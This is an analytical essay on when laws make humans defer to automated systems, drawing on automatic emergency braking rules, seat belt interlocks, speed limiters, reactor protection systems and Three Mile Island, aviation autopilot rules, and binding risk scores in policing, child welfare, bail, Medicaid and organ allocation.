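The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires these systems to work at up to 90 mph when there is a vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph when there is a pedestrian. On the test track, the car must not touch the target. It must stop for a stationary car from any speed up to 50 mph without the driver braking, and from up to 62 mph if the driver also brakes. In one of the hardest tests, two cars travel at 50 mph as little as 12 metres (about half a second)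 apart, and the one in front brakes hard. Some pedestrian tests take place in the dark, because about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen then.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. NHTSA calculated this from track tests and the risk of injury at different impact speeds, rather than from crash records as it had for ESC, because almost no car on sale met the new standard. Crash records do exist for the weaker AEB systems already on the road, and IIHS has found that they halve front-to-rear crashes and reduce pedestrian crashes by about a quarter.

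#### What the driver can switch off

Standard 127 forbids manufacturers from fitting a switch whose only purpose is to turn off automatic emergency braking (AEB), except in police vehicles. AEB may shut down when the driver selects a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive, or turns on another system that interferes with it. It may also shut down when it detects a fault, as long as a warning light tells the driver. AEB must turn back on the next time the vehicle is started, unless the vehicle is in low-range four-wheel drive.

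But Standard 127 does not require AEB to keep braking when the driver disagrees. In the track tests without cruise control, the test driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, so a system that stops braking when a driver presses the accelerator firmly can still pass. Drivers cannot turn AEB off in advance but may be able to cancel it as it brakes. The US standard for ESC does almost the opposite, since it lets drivers turn ESC off before a journey but leaves them no practical way to resist it in the middle of a skid. Standard 127 therefore mandates equipment and restricts one kind of override, but it is not a full deference rule.

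#### The carmakers' objections

Several carmakers and their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider. They were most worried about false alarms. To avoid all contact at high speed, AEB has to brake earlier, when a crash is less certain. Toyota argued that no system can predict what the driver in front intends to do. Volkswagen said that pedestrians often step out of the way, so a car that brakes early for them might be hit from behind when it didn't need to brake.

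NHTSA (2024) replied that the companies had no data showing that false alarms would become more common. This was true, but NHTSA had no data on this either and assumed that the rate would stay the same as in current cars. Its better argument was that it estimated the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs, so false alarms would have to do a great deal of harm to outweigh them. The standard also includes two tests for false alarms, one of which uses a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. For other cases the agency relies on its power to order recalls, and manufacturers have already recalled cars for braking without cause.

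The companies also asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. The agency calculated that in pedestrian crashes alone this would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 more moderate or serious ones and one more death each year. The monetary cost was about 5% of the benefits of pedestrian AEB. By that estimate, a slightly looser standard would keep most of the benefit, but it is unknown whether it would also reduce false alarms.

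Another request was to let a car pass if it avoided contact in, say, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused, reasoning that other brake tests allow repeated attempts because human test drivers vary, whereas here a machine does the braking. It also pointed to rapid progress. In IIHS tests at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car on every run rose from 10% to 56% in a single model year. The best car in NHTSA's 2023 tests cost less than the average new car. But even that car touched the vehicle ahead in three of five runs of one test, at about 5 km/h or less, and a single touch fails the final standard.

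The companies did win some changes. In one test, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. The Alliance showed that the permitted variation in positions could leave a narrow car only 0.15 seconds to react. NHTSA confirmed the problem and changed the test.

The carmakers had real evidence for allowing an off switch. Volkswagen had data on more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where the rules allow drivers to turn AEB off. Drivers switched it off on fewer than 0.005% of more than 12 million trips, and only 0.2% of the cars had it switched off more than ten times. If Americans behaved the same way, allowing a switch would lead to very few additional deaths. It would also help in the unusual situations the companies listed, such as parades, off-road driving and roads whose layout causes false alarms. NHTSA answered that American roads and drivers are different, which is true, but it gave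 no evidence that the difference would be large enough to matter. It had also allowed an off switch for ESC, even though it expected ESC to save many more lives than AEB.

#### The proposed delay

In November 2024 the Alliance's president called the decision to keep most of the standard "disastrous". Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) describe what followed in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The Alliance went to court on 17 January 2025. Three days later, the new Trump administration told agencies to review rules that had not yet taken effect. NHTSA delayed its November amendments until 20 March 2025 (NHTSA, 2025), and the court suspended the case at the government's request. The deadline for carmakers stayed at September 2029.

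On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed moving that deadline to September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. The 2029 date remains in force unless the agency adopts the proposal. NHTSA said that preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown problems at high speed and in low light, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Two years earlier, the agency had cited the pace of progress to defend the original date. It is now also asking for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking, after earlier calling carmakers' fears about both speculative.

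Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of insurers and safety and consumer groups, opposed the proposal the same day. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, its president, Chase (2026), called it an "unnecessary delay" because 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and the industry had been given more than five years. The 90% figure includes weaker systems, so it does not show that carmakers can meet the standard by 2029. Chase also found it odd that the government was delaying automatic braking while speeding up the approval of driverless cars. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the government has even proposed dropping the brake pedal from some of these cars. IIHS was milder, praising the carmakers for going beyond their original promise and advising buyers to check that a vehicle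 has AEB until the federal standard takes effect.

If the regulators' estimates are roughly right, PTC cost about 20 times as much as its benefits were worth, but it is in full operation. AEB may be delayed until 2031, even though its benefits are worth about 20 times its cost. The difference is partly legal. After Chatsworth, Congress set the PTC deadline by statute, so only Congress could change it. Congress let the regulator set the AEB deadline, and the regulator can change it by amending its own rule. The systems also affect different people. PTC applies to a few dozen railways and their professional drivers, whereas a car that brakes for no reason annoys or frightens its owner, who may complain to the manufacturer or to a member of Congress.

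### The seat belt interlock of 1974

American regulators had already learned how strongly motorists can react. In the early 1970s most Americans did not wear seat belts. NHTSA's rules for the 1974 model year led manufacturers to fit nearly all new cars with an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats fastened their belts.

The interlock raised belt use far above the level in the previous year's models, but many owners hated it. A bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting, and many people had the device disconnected or fastened the belt permanently behind them. In October 1974, about a year after the first of these cars went on sale, Congress banned NHTSA from requiring interlocks or warning buzzers that lasted longer than eight seconds. Congress removed the restriction on buzzers in 2012. NHTSA still may not require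 an interlock, but manufacturers may offer one.

Congress acted against the seat belt interlock without evidence that seat belts failed to save lives. The interlock differed from electronic stability control (ESC) mainly in how often it got in the way of drivers who were in no danger. Most drivers rarely notice ESC, and when they do, they are already skidding. With the interlock, drivers had to buckle up before every trip, even to move the car ten metres out of the garage. It also mainly protected the person it annoyed, so drivers could say that the risk was their own business. That argument is weaker against automatic emergency braking, which also protects pedestrians and people in other cars, but frequent false alarms could provoke a similar reaction.

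### Speed limiters

Lawmakers have found it easier to impose such devices on people who have already broken the law. All US states provide for at least some convicted drunk drivers to have alcohol interlocks, which require a breath test before the car will start. A few states are now applying the same idea to speeding, using a device that checks the car's position against a map of speed limits and prevents the driver from accelerating beyond the limit.

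Virginia's law took effect in July 2026 and lets courts order a limiter instead of a licence suspension for people convicted of extreme speeding. Tampering with the device is a crime. In Washington State, the licensing department will impose limiters from 2029 on drivers who have lost their licences for offences such as reckless driving or racing, but the device will allow a few overrides each month. These laws are too new to have produced evidence on crashes.

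Since July 2024 the European Union has required speed assistance in every new car sold there, but it leaves the driver in charge. The system must detect the speed limit from cameras, maps or both, and respond when the driver exceeds it. Manufacturers can choose a system that slows the car, pushes back against the driver's foot, vibrates or just beeps. If the system slows the car, the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator a little harder, or switch it off until the next start. The EU's legislators said drivers should be able to switch it off because the system can make mistakes, for example in bad weather, or when markings at roadworks conflict or signs are missing or misleading.

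An American limiter can make the same mistakes, and a driver under a court order has much less freedom to correct them. But the Virginia court is dealing with somebody convicted of driving at extreme speed, who might otherwise not drive at all. The EU's rule covers everyone who buys a new car, including careful drivers who would usually notice that a 30 km/h sign belonged to roadworks that had finished. A limiter that makes occasional errors could therefore be a reasonable condition for the convicted driver but a poor substitute for the judgment of most others.

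## Nuclear and aviation rules that limit manual control

US rules require nuclear reactors to shut down in an emergency without waiting for a person's decision. Operators cannot stop an emergency shutdown once it has begun, whereas a driver may be able to cancel automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. Aviation also relies on automation to hold a precise altitude in crowded airspace and to land in thick fog, although pilots keep more control than some accounts suggest.

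### How a reactor protection system works

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going, so putting all the rods into the core stops it within seconds. Engineers call this a trip. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, and a trip cuts the current so that the rods fall.

The protection system determines when the reactor trips. It typically measures each important quantity, such as pressure, with four separate sensors, each with its own electronic channel. A channel votes for a trip when its reading passes a set limit. Under two-out-of-four logic, the reactor trips when at least two channels vote for it.

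This arrangement reduces both misses and false alarms. Suppose each channel misses 1% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1% of tests without one, and that the channels fail independently. The system misses an emergency only if three or four channels miss it, and trips needlessly only if at least two give false alarms together:

chance of a miss = 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

chance of a false alarm = 1 − 0.99⁴ − 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.0006

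If a single vote could trip the reactor, misses would be even rarer, but the chance of a false alarm would rise to about 4%. According to guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2011), staff can also take one channel out of service for testing, which leaves two-out-of-three logic.

The calculation fails if one fault affects all four channels, as a software error could if they all run identical software. The NRC considers it generally impossible to prove that a digital system has no errors, so it expects designers to show that the plant could cope with a common-mode failure, for instance by using a backup built on different technology. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires pressurised water reactors to have equipment of a different design that starts emergency feedwater automatically if the trip system fails.

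### Starting automatically and running to completion

The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* require, under Criterion 20, that the protection system automatically start the systems needed to protect the fuel during foreseeable disturbances and respond to accidents. Other criteria require that no single failure disable the protection and that the system fail into a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, if it loses power.

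Clause 5.2 of IEEE 603, a standard written by an engineers' association, requires a protective action, once begun, to continue until it is complete. Someone must then act deliberately to return the system to normal. Federal regulations make the standard's 1991 edition binding on newer designs, while many older plants may follow an earlier standard instead, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

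Designers meet this requirement with a "seal-in", a circuit that keeps the action going after the original signal ends. Without one, emergency pumps might raise the pressure just enough to switch themselves off, and the pressure would start falling again.

Clause 5.2 governs the design of the equipment and does not rule out deliberate intervention by operators. In a trip, the rods are in the core before anyone could intervene. Emergency cooling can run for hours, however, and operators can reduce the flow or stop the pumps. Whether they should depends on their procedures and the plant's licence conditions.

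Operators can always shut a reactor down by hand, although they cannot stop the protection system from doing so. The NRC's guidance requires that a computer fault not prevent them from starting protective functions by hand, and that the control room have controls unaffected by a failure of the safety software. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the protection system ordered a trip, but the circuit breakers that should have released the rods did not open. An operator tripped the reactor by hand within half a minute.

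### The first minutes of an accident

Nuclear plant designers usually assume that operators will take no useful action in the first minutes of an accident, so the plant must stay within its safety limits without them. American designers have commonly allowed at least 10 minutes for this, and British and German practice is 30. A crew facing a hundred alarms needs time to work out what has happened, and a hurried diagnosis may be wrong.

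This assumption sets what the equipment must achieve, and a crew that understands the problem after three minutes may still act. But a designer who wants to rely on that crew has to justify it. The NRC accepts manual action as a backup for failed software only if operators have enough time to perform it reliably. Westinghouse designed a newer reactor, the AP1000, to need no operator action for 72 hours after the accidents considered in its design. It relies largely on gravity and natural circulation to move cooling water.

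### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, showed how much damage operators could do by overruling a machine that had responded correctly. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. The valve should have closed seconds later, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

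After about two minutes, the falling pressure automatically started the high-pressure emergency cooling pumps. Within another three minutes, the operators switched off one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other.

They did this because they believed the reactor had too much water. No instrument showed the water level in the core, so they relied on the rising level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. Their training had warned them not to let the tank fill completely, because without a cushion of steam a pressure surge could damage the pipes. A high level in the pressuriser normally means there is plenty of water everywhere else. This time water was boiling inside the reactor system, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressuriser while the total amount fell.

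A light on the control panel also misled the crew. It went out when the relief valve received the electrical signal to close, and they took this to mean that the valve had closed. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, until someone shut another valve behind it, and about half the core melted.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. That is strong evidence for letting this particular protective action continue. But the operators were following one part of their training, not simply instinct, when they gave the pressuriser level reading priority over a pressure gauge that supported the opposite conclusion.

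A similar incident had occurred in 1977, when operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut back emergency cooling after the same kind of valve stuck open. That reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, then urged the company to tell its customers to leave the pumps running, but the company had not sent the instruction by the time of the accident.

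The seal-in requirement would not have prevented the mistake, because the operators intervened deliberately. About a week later, the NRC told plants of the same make when operators could stop the pumps. After an automatic start, the pumps had to keep running until a separate low-pressure cooling system had worked steadily for 20 minutes, or until the pumps had run for 20 minutes and the water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. The second condition required operators to check the temperature margin, which the pressuriser level had not shown.

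### Permission to break the rules in an emergency

A fixed instruction can be wrong in an accident that nobody foresaw. In 1983, four years after Three Mile Island, the NRC added a provision allowing a plant to depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications, the detailed operating limits attached to its licence. Section 50.54(x) in the eCFR permits "reasonable action" in an emergency when the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no action within the licence's terms that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

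At an operating plant, a licensed senior operator or someone of higher rank must approve the departure beforehand, according to NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. The plant must also report the departure to the NRC. These rules let the crew act in an emergency without waiting for the NRC's permission, while keeping any one person from secretly ignoring a limit.

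The provision gives operators legal authority but does not improve their information. A crew that misread its instruments, as the crew at Three Mile Island did, might sincerely believe that stopping the pumps was immediately necessary. A senior operator's approval helps only if that operator notices the mistake, and someone looking at the same pressuriser level might not. But without the provision, a crew that correctly saw that a rule was making an accident worse would have to break the law or let the accident continue.

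The NRC kept this exception in the new reactor licensing framework it published in March 2026. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* repeats it almost word for word. The same section allows reactors to adjust their output to demand from the electricity grid if an operator, an automated control system or a cautiously set protection system can immediately refuse a demand that would endanger the plant, so the safeguard can be either a person or a machine.

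### Flying 1,000 feet apart

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds an existing model for mandatory automation in the rules for high-altitude flight, describing them as "humans-out-of-the-loop rules" under which pilots "give up controls in riskier proximities". The text of the rules supports only part of this description.

Aircraft measure altitude from air pressure, and the measurement becomes less precise in thin air. Controllers therefore used to keep aircraft 2,000 feet apart vertically above about 29,000 feet. Better equipment allowed regulators to halve the gap in reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM) airspace. FAA's *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum* (2019) defines this as airspace between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet where aircraft fly 1,000 feet apart.

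To qualify, an aircraft must have two independent systems for measuring altitude and at least one automatic system for controlling it. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the automatic system to keep the aircraft within 65 feet of the chosen altitude in straight and level flight through calm air. *RVSM Maintenance*, a guide from the aviation trade association NATA, explains that an alert must also sound if the displayed altitude differs too much from the selected one, which on older designs means by more than 300 feet.

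Altitude measurement has separate limits. For a group of aircraft of the same design, the average error may not exceed 80 feet at the worst point in the normal range of flight conditions. The average plus three standard deviations, which should cover nearly all the aircraft, may not exceed 200 feet. If two aircraft were meant to be 1,000 feet apart, and each was off towards the other by 200 feet in measurement and 65 feet in control, they would still pass 470 feet apart.

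The operator also needs authorisation. Within the US, operators no longer need separate written authorisation for aircraft with suitable equipment for broadcasting their position, but they do for flights abroad, according to *Do you need an LOA/OpSpec to operate in RVSM airspace?* on Code7700, a website for pilots. The page also reproduces ICAO's requirement that the automatic altitude system should be working normally before the aircraft enters RVSM airspace.

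These rules still allow the pilot to disconnect the autopilot. Crews normally keep altitude hold engaged in level cruise, but they may disconnect it in turbulence or when the aircraft needs retrimming. They must then hold the assigned altitude by hand, using a primary altimeter. If the system fails or the crew can't hold the altitude, they must tell the controller, who can provide more separation or direct the aircraft out of the airspace. The crew must leave the assigned altitude if a resolution advisory requires it.

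The RVSM rule therefore makes certain equipment a condition of entering the airspace, but it does not require deference to automation. The autopilot holds an altitude that the controller assigned and the pilot selected, so it makes no judgment that could conflict with theirs. Lobel is right that regulators would not allow routine flight at this spacing with manual flying alone, but the rule does not support forbidding a person to intervene.

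### Landing without seeing the runway

Lobel also calls the autopilot aviation's "gold standard" in harsh weather, which is closer to the truth for fog. On an ordinary instrument approach, radio signals guide the aircraft down to a decision height, often 200 feet, where the pilot must climb away unless the runway or its lights are visible. Category III landings, the most demanding kind, have a decision height below 100 feet or none at all. Regulators normally require these landings to be automatic, although they have approved some aircraft for manual landings with guidance projected in front of the pilot's eyes.

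Under long-standing European limits, the best-equipped aircraft may land with as little as 75 metres of visibility. An airliner touching down at 140 knots covers that distance in about a second. A pilot with a decision height of 50 feet has roughly four seconds before reaching the runway, which is enough time to reject the landing but not to line up the aircraft by eye.

To have an automatic landing system approved, manufacturers must show that the aircraft will touch down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway no more than once in a million landings. The same limit applies to landing with the outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centreline. Engineers cannot test this with real landings alone, so they simulate large numbers of them with different winds, weights and signal errors, and use flight tests to check that the simulation is realistic. Airlines must then train their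 crews and demonstrate that the system works in service.

Landing in the lowest visibility requires "fail-operational" equipment, which can complete the landing after a single fault. After a fault, a simpler "fail-passive" system disconnects without destabilizing the aircraft, and the pilot normally climbs away. Regulators restrict attempts to land by hand, but with either system the pilot may disconnect the autopilot or abandon the landing at any time.

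Strong winds often reverse the preference for automatic landing. Manufacturers demonstrate automatic landing only up to certain wind speeds, which are often lower than the limits for manual landing. A pilot facing a severe crosswind in clear air may have to land manually, so "harsh weather" is too broad a category for deciding whether the pilot or the autopilot should fly.

### Why automation suits these tasks

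Regulators could rely on machines here because each task is narrow. A protection system compares a few measurements with set limits, and an altitude hold maintains a single number. NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), a draft, calls for a reactor's safety system to always produce the same outputs from the same inputs. That condition would be hard to meet with software that kept learning after installation.

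Independent sensors let the equipment detect many of its own faults. The original 737 MAX lacked this protection, and its flight control software could act on a single faulty sensor. Lack of time matters most as a reason for automation in reactor trips and landings in fog. Pilots in level cruise usually have time to think, and the better reason for automation there is that people are poor at holding an altitude precisely for hours.

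There is also a known safe state that the machine or the crew can move to when something goes wrong. A pilot can climb away from the runway, and a controller can give an aircraft more room. Tripping a reactor is only the first step, because the fuel needs cooling for days afterward. Just after a trip, radioactive decay in the fuel still produces about 6% of the reactor's full-power heat. At Three Mile Island, the trip worked within seconds, and the operators made their mistake during the cooling that followed.

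## Officials bound by scores and rankings

Engineers can design a reactor to shut down when its readings are in doubt, but an official deciding whether to jail a defendant or investigate a family has no such safe option. Jailing someone who would have returned to court does serious harm, and so does releasing someone who goes on to attack a witness. Some governments have still tied these decisions to computed scores, partly because officials using their own judgment treated similar cases very differently.

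### How a score comes to bind

The mildest way to give a score legal force is to make it the default, so that the decision follows the score unless an official chooses otherwise. The law can go further by attaching a fixed consequence to a threshold, such as police protection for everyone rated at high risk. It may also let officials override the score in only one direction, or require written reasons for any departure, which leaves them free in principle but makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

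US states have mostly avoided binding officials to risk scores in criminal cases. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, describes the scores as advisory rather than presumptive or mandatory. Advisory scores may have little effect on decisions. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. They did not object to algorithms in principle, but explained away disagreements with the score by saying that it gave too much weight to the past and left out the context.

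### Domestic violence risk in Spain

Spanish police have used VioGén since July 2007 to assess the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. The current rules are in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an order from the interior ministry's security department that took effect on 30 June 2025. An officer checks the facts where possible with the woman, the suspect, witnesses and documents, then fills in a form. VioGén automatically assigns a low, medium, high or extreme level of risk.

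Police may raise that level if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover and think the woman needs better protection. The order gives them no power to lower it, either at the first assessment or at later ones. In effect:

final level = the higher of the computed level and the officer's own

Each risk level triggers protective measures that officers may add to but not leave out. It also sets the deadline for the next routine assessment, which is 72 hours at extreme risk, a week at high risk and 30 days at medium risk.

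The one-way override makes sense if underestimating the danger is much worse than overestimating it. But it also prevents officers from correcting the computer's overestimates. Suppose VioGén rates 100 women too high, and experienced officers would have noticed 60 of those errors. All 100 still get the extra protection, which at the extreme level means a round-the-clock guard, and the officers who provide it are not available to anyone else. When a case needs more than officers can provide, the order only requires them to report and record the shortage.

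Police can depart from VioGén's risk ratings, but a 2014 study found that they accepted them 95% of the time, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. That could reflect automation bias or good ratings, and the study predates the current rules. The article describes a woman in Benalmádena whom VioGén rated at medium risk in January 2025. A court refused her a restraining order, and three weeks later she died in a fire at her home. Police arrested her former partner over the fire. Their follow-up for a medium rating was not yet due, but a high rating would have required one within a week.

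A single death can't show whether the ratings are good, because killings are very rare even among women who go to the police. In a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the ministry said that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women assessed were later killed, or roughly 240. Suppose a test identified 90% of those women in advance and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. It would flag about 41,000 women, of whom about one in 186 would be killed.

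Outsiders have had little chance to check VioGén's accuracy. In 2018 Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, offered the ministry a free, confidential audit, but the ministry did not take up the offer. Eticas then used interviews and public records to produce its own study, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, and concluded that VioGén undervalued psychological violence. The ministry's head of research on gender violence dismissed the study because it did not use VioGén's data.

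Officers also affect the level through what they enter in the form. *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género* (2023) discusses a Spanish judgment that faulted Civil Guard officers for leaving out decisive information.

### The investigation threshold in Allegheny County

Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide more than 80 times a day whether to investigate a report. Since 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20 based on the estimated probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The tool covers reports that state law lets the county either investigate or dismiss.

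Under Allegheny County's current protocol, a score of 18 to 20 makes investigation the default if a child under 16 lives in the household, and a score of 1 to 12 makes dismissal the default if all the children are at least seven (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Supervisors may override either default. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare*, a blog post that gives slightly different thresholds, reports that screeners need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a high-risk report but not to investigate a low-risk one.

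Allegheny County used to call the upper threshold of its Family Screening Tool "mandatory", but a flagged report did not oblige anyone to investigate, according to the Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Staff followed the default of investigating in only 61% of flagged cases between December 2016 and November 2018. Another study, cited in the county's 2024 summary, found that supervisors overrode the default in about a quarter of flagged cases.

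Even so, the tool seems to have changed whom the county investigates. Before the county adopted it, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. Afterwards, investigations became less common at low scores and more common at high ones. One study in the summary compared these reports with others the tool did not cover. It estimated that among the highest-risk reports, the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8.

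These studies are less informative about whether children are safer. One found that the share of reports that led the county to open a case fell by 20%, but it fell by a similar amount among reports outside the tool's scope. The best evidence on injuries comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, where the gap between Black and white children in hospital stays for injuries narrowed by 56%. That is encouraging, but the trial tested a different tool, and the gap could narrow without injuries falling overall.

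### Kentucky's bail law

In 2011 Kentucky's legislature tried to make judges rely more on risk scores they could already consult. House Bill 463 required judges to consider the score when setting bail. If a defendant poses a low risk, the court "shall" order release without requiring money in advance. The same applies to moderate-risk defendants, but the judge must also consider conditions such as electronic monitoring.

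Judges could depart from this default if they gave a reason, according to Albright's slides *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. The statute also refers to a defendant who poses a low risk, not one with a low score, so a judge who distrusted the score could find that the duty did not apply. Kentucky's Supreme Court added guidelines stating that nothing in them limited a court's discretion over release.

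Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen from 63% to 100%. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that it rose only to 67%. The median judge departed from the default about two-thirds of the time. Judges changed their practice more at first but gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also increased.

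In *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Slobogin (2023) uses Kentucky as evidence that scores should normally bind judges, provided that researchers have validated them on local data and keep checking them. He argues that judges who remain free to depart from the scores will drift back towards detention, and Kentucky's experience supports that prediction. But he writes that the early rise in releases apparently did not increase crime, which is hard to reconcile with Stevenson's results. He concedes that crime and missed court dates might rise if scores became binding.

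His proposal is more persuasive as a limit on detention than as a reason for it. Barring judges from detaining anyone without a high score would protect many people who pose little risk. But he cites a New Mexico study in which 71% of the people with the highest score were false positives. On those figures, requiring judges to detain everyone with a high score would jail more people by mistake than correctly.

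### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas left its officials the least discretion. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers to help some disabled and older people at home. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas assessed each person and used their professional judgment to set the weekly hours of care. After that, nurses still visited, but an algorithm sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours, and the nurses could not change the result.

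The state wanted more consistent decisions. Some people gained hours, but others lost many. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. The nurses who visited people like her could not explain the cuts. Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas eventually found that the software did not handle diabetes properly and that a coding error had given many people with cerebral palsy too few hours.

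In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting several people whose hours the algorithm had cut. It held that they were likely to win because the department had not given the public proper notice of the new method and a chance to comment. A trial judge permanently barred the algorithm on similar grounds in 2018, and the state later adopted a different assessment. A state that followed the correct procedure could still use an algorithm, because the courts did not decide that only a nurse may set someone's hours.

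### The order of organ offers

When somebody in the United States donates an organ after death, a computer ranks the patients who could receive it. For a kidney, the ranking depends on waiting time, immune compatibility, distance and other factors. The local organ procurement organisation, which arranges the donation, must generally offer the kidney to patients in that order. A surgeon may refuse it for a patient but must record why, and cannot choose which patient gets it next.

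Under an exception in federal regulations, a hospital may transplant an organ into any medically suitable patient if it would otherwise go unused. This is sensible because a kidney deteriorates outside the body, and hundreds of refusals can use up the time available. But the exception depends on a prediction that is hard to check afterwards. If staff skip 50 patients and transplant the kidney successfully into the 51st, nobody can be sure that it would otherwise have been wasted.

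In February 2025 *The New York Times* reported that patients had been skipped in nearly a fifth of transplants from deceased donors the year before, about six times as often as a few years earlier. The federal agency that oversees the transplant network has since pressed it to track and reduce offers made out of sequence. Procurement organisations say that skipping saves organs. The share of recovered kidneys that went unused did not fall as skipping grew, which weakens their claim, though they were also recovering more kidneys from older and sicker donors.

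An out-of-sequence offer takes an opportunity from a particular person, who usually never finds out. That makes a stricter rule more attractive here than in Allegheny County, where investigating one family does not normally require dismissing a report about another.

### A right to a better decision

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses legal scholar Aziz Huq's argument that people should have a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he disagrees with the many lawyers who believe people should be able to have a human decide matters as serious as these. Human officials are also biased and often can't explain themselves. If a machine does better on accuracy, fairness and privacy, insisting on a human leads to a worse decision. When an algorithm is flawed, Huq would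 improve it instead of sending its results to a person for review.

Organ allocation is a good example in his favour. Hospitals used to estimate kidney function with a formula that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than they were. This could delay when those patients began to build up waiting time, and so lower their place in the ranking. In 2022 the transplant network banned the formula, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the formula had affected. Thousands of patients benefited. Letting individual doctors depart from the ranking would have been much less reliable, since doctors had themselves used the formula for years.

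Coglianese's argument applies only if the machine does better than people in practice, and he wants agencies to test and audit their systems thoroughly. Arkansas's algorithm would not have met that condition. But its errors came to light because people who had lost their care went to court, which suggests that a right to challenge individual decisions is one way to improve the machines. Coglianese also accepts that people may do better in unusual cases and in choices about basic values.

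### Hearing, reasons and discretion

A binding score may prevent officials from fulfilling some of their duties under public law. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) identifies several duties in English law that could apply when officials rely too heavily on a computer. Officials must take reasonable steps to learn the relevant facts, consider what is relevant, and not "fetter" their discretion by automatically following a rule or another body's opinion. In a 1970 case, for example, a court overturned a minister's refusal of permission to dig for gravel because he had in effect let the agriculture ministry decide.

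Spain's rules partly meet the duty to hear the person. Police must try to check the form against several sources, and must tell the woman her risk level and the main reasons for it in a way that leaves a legal record. Only 35% of the women Eticas interviewed had learned their score, so this is an improvement if those interviews were typical. A fact that the form leaves out can raise the level but cannot lower it, so the man whom the police are assessing is not protected if the form omits a fact in his favour. This matters less while the result is a patrol outside the woman's home than it would if the level bound a judge deciding whether to jail him.

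The duty to give reasons was the hardest for Arkansas to meet. Coglianese has compared an algorithm to a thermometer, which an inspector can rely on without explaining how it works, as long as it is accurate. The analogy fits a reactor's temperature sensor better than an algorithm that allots hours of care. Dobbs could not have corrected an error about her condition without knowing which answers had reduced her hours, and evidence that the algorithm was accurate on average would not have identified them.

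The rule against fettering discretion limits what agencies can do on their own, but not what a legislature can require. Pennsylvania law lets Allegheny County choose whether to investigate. Under the English principle, a county manager who ordered staff to follow the score in every case would be giving that choice away, but a default with a real override avoids the problem. Staff departed from the default in 39% of cases, which suggests that the override was real. If the state legislature required an investigation at a score of 18, the county would have no discretion to fetter.

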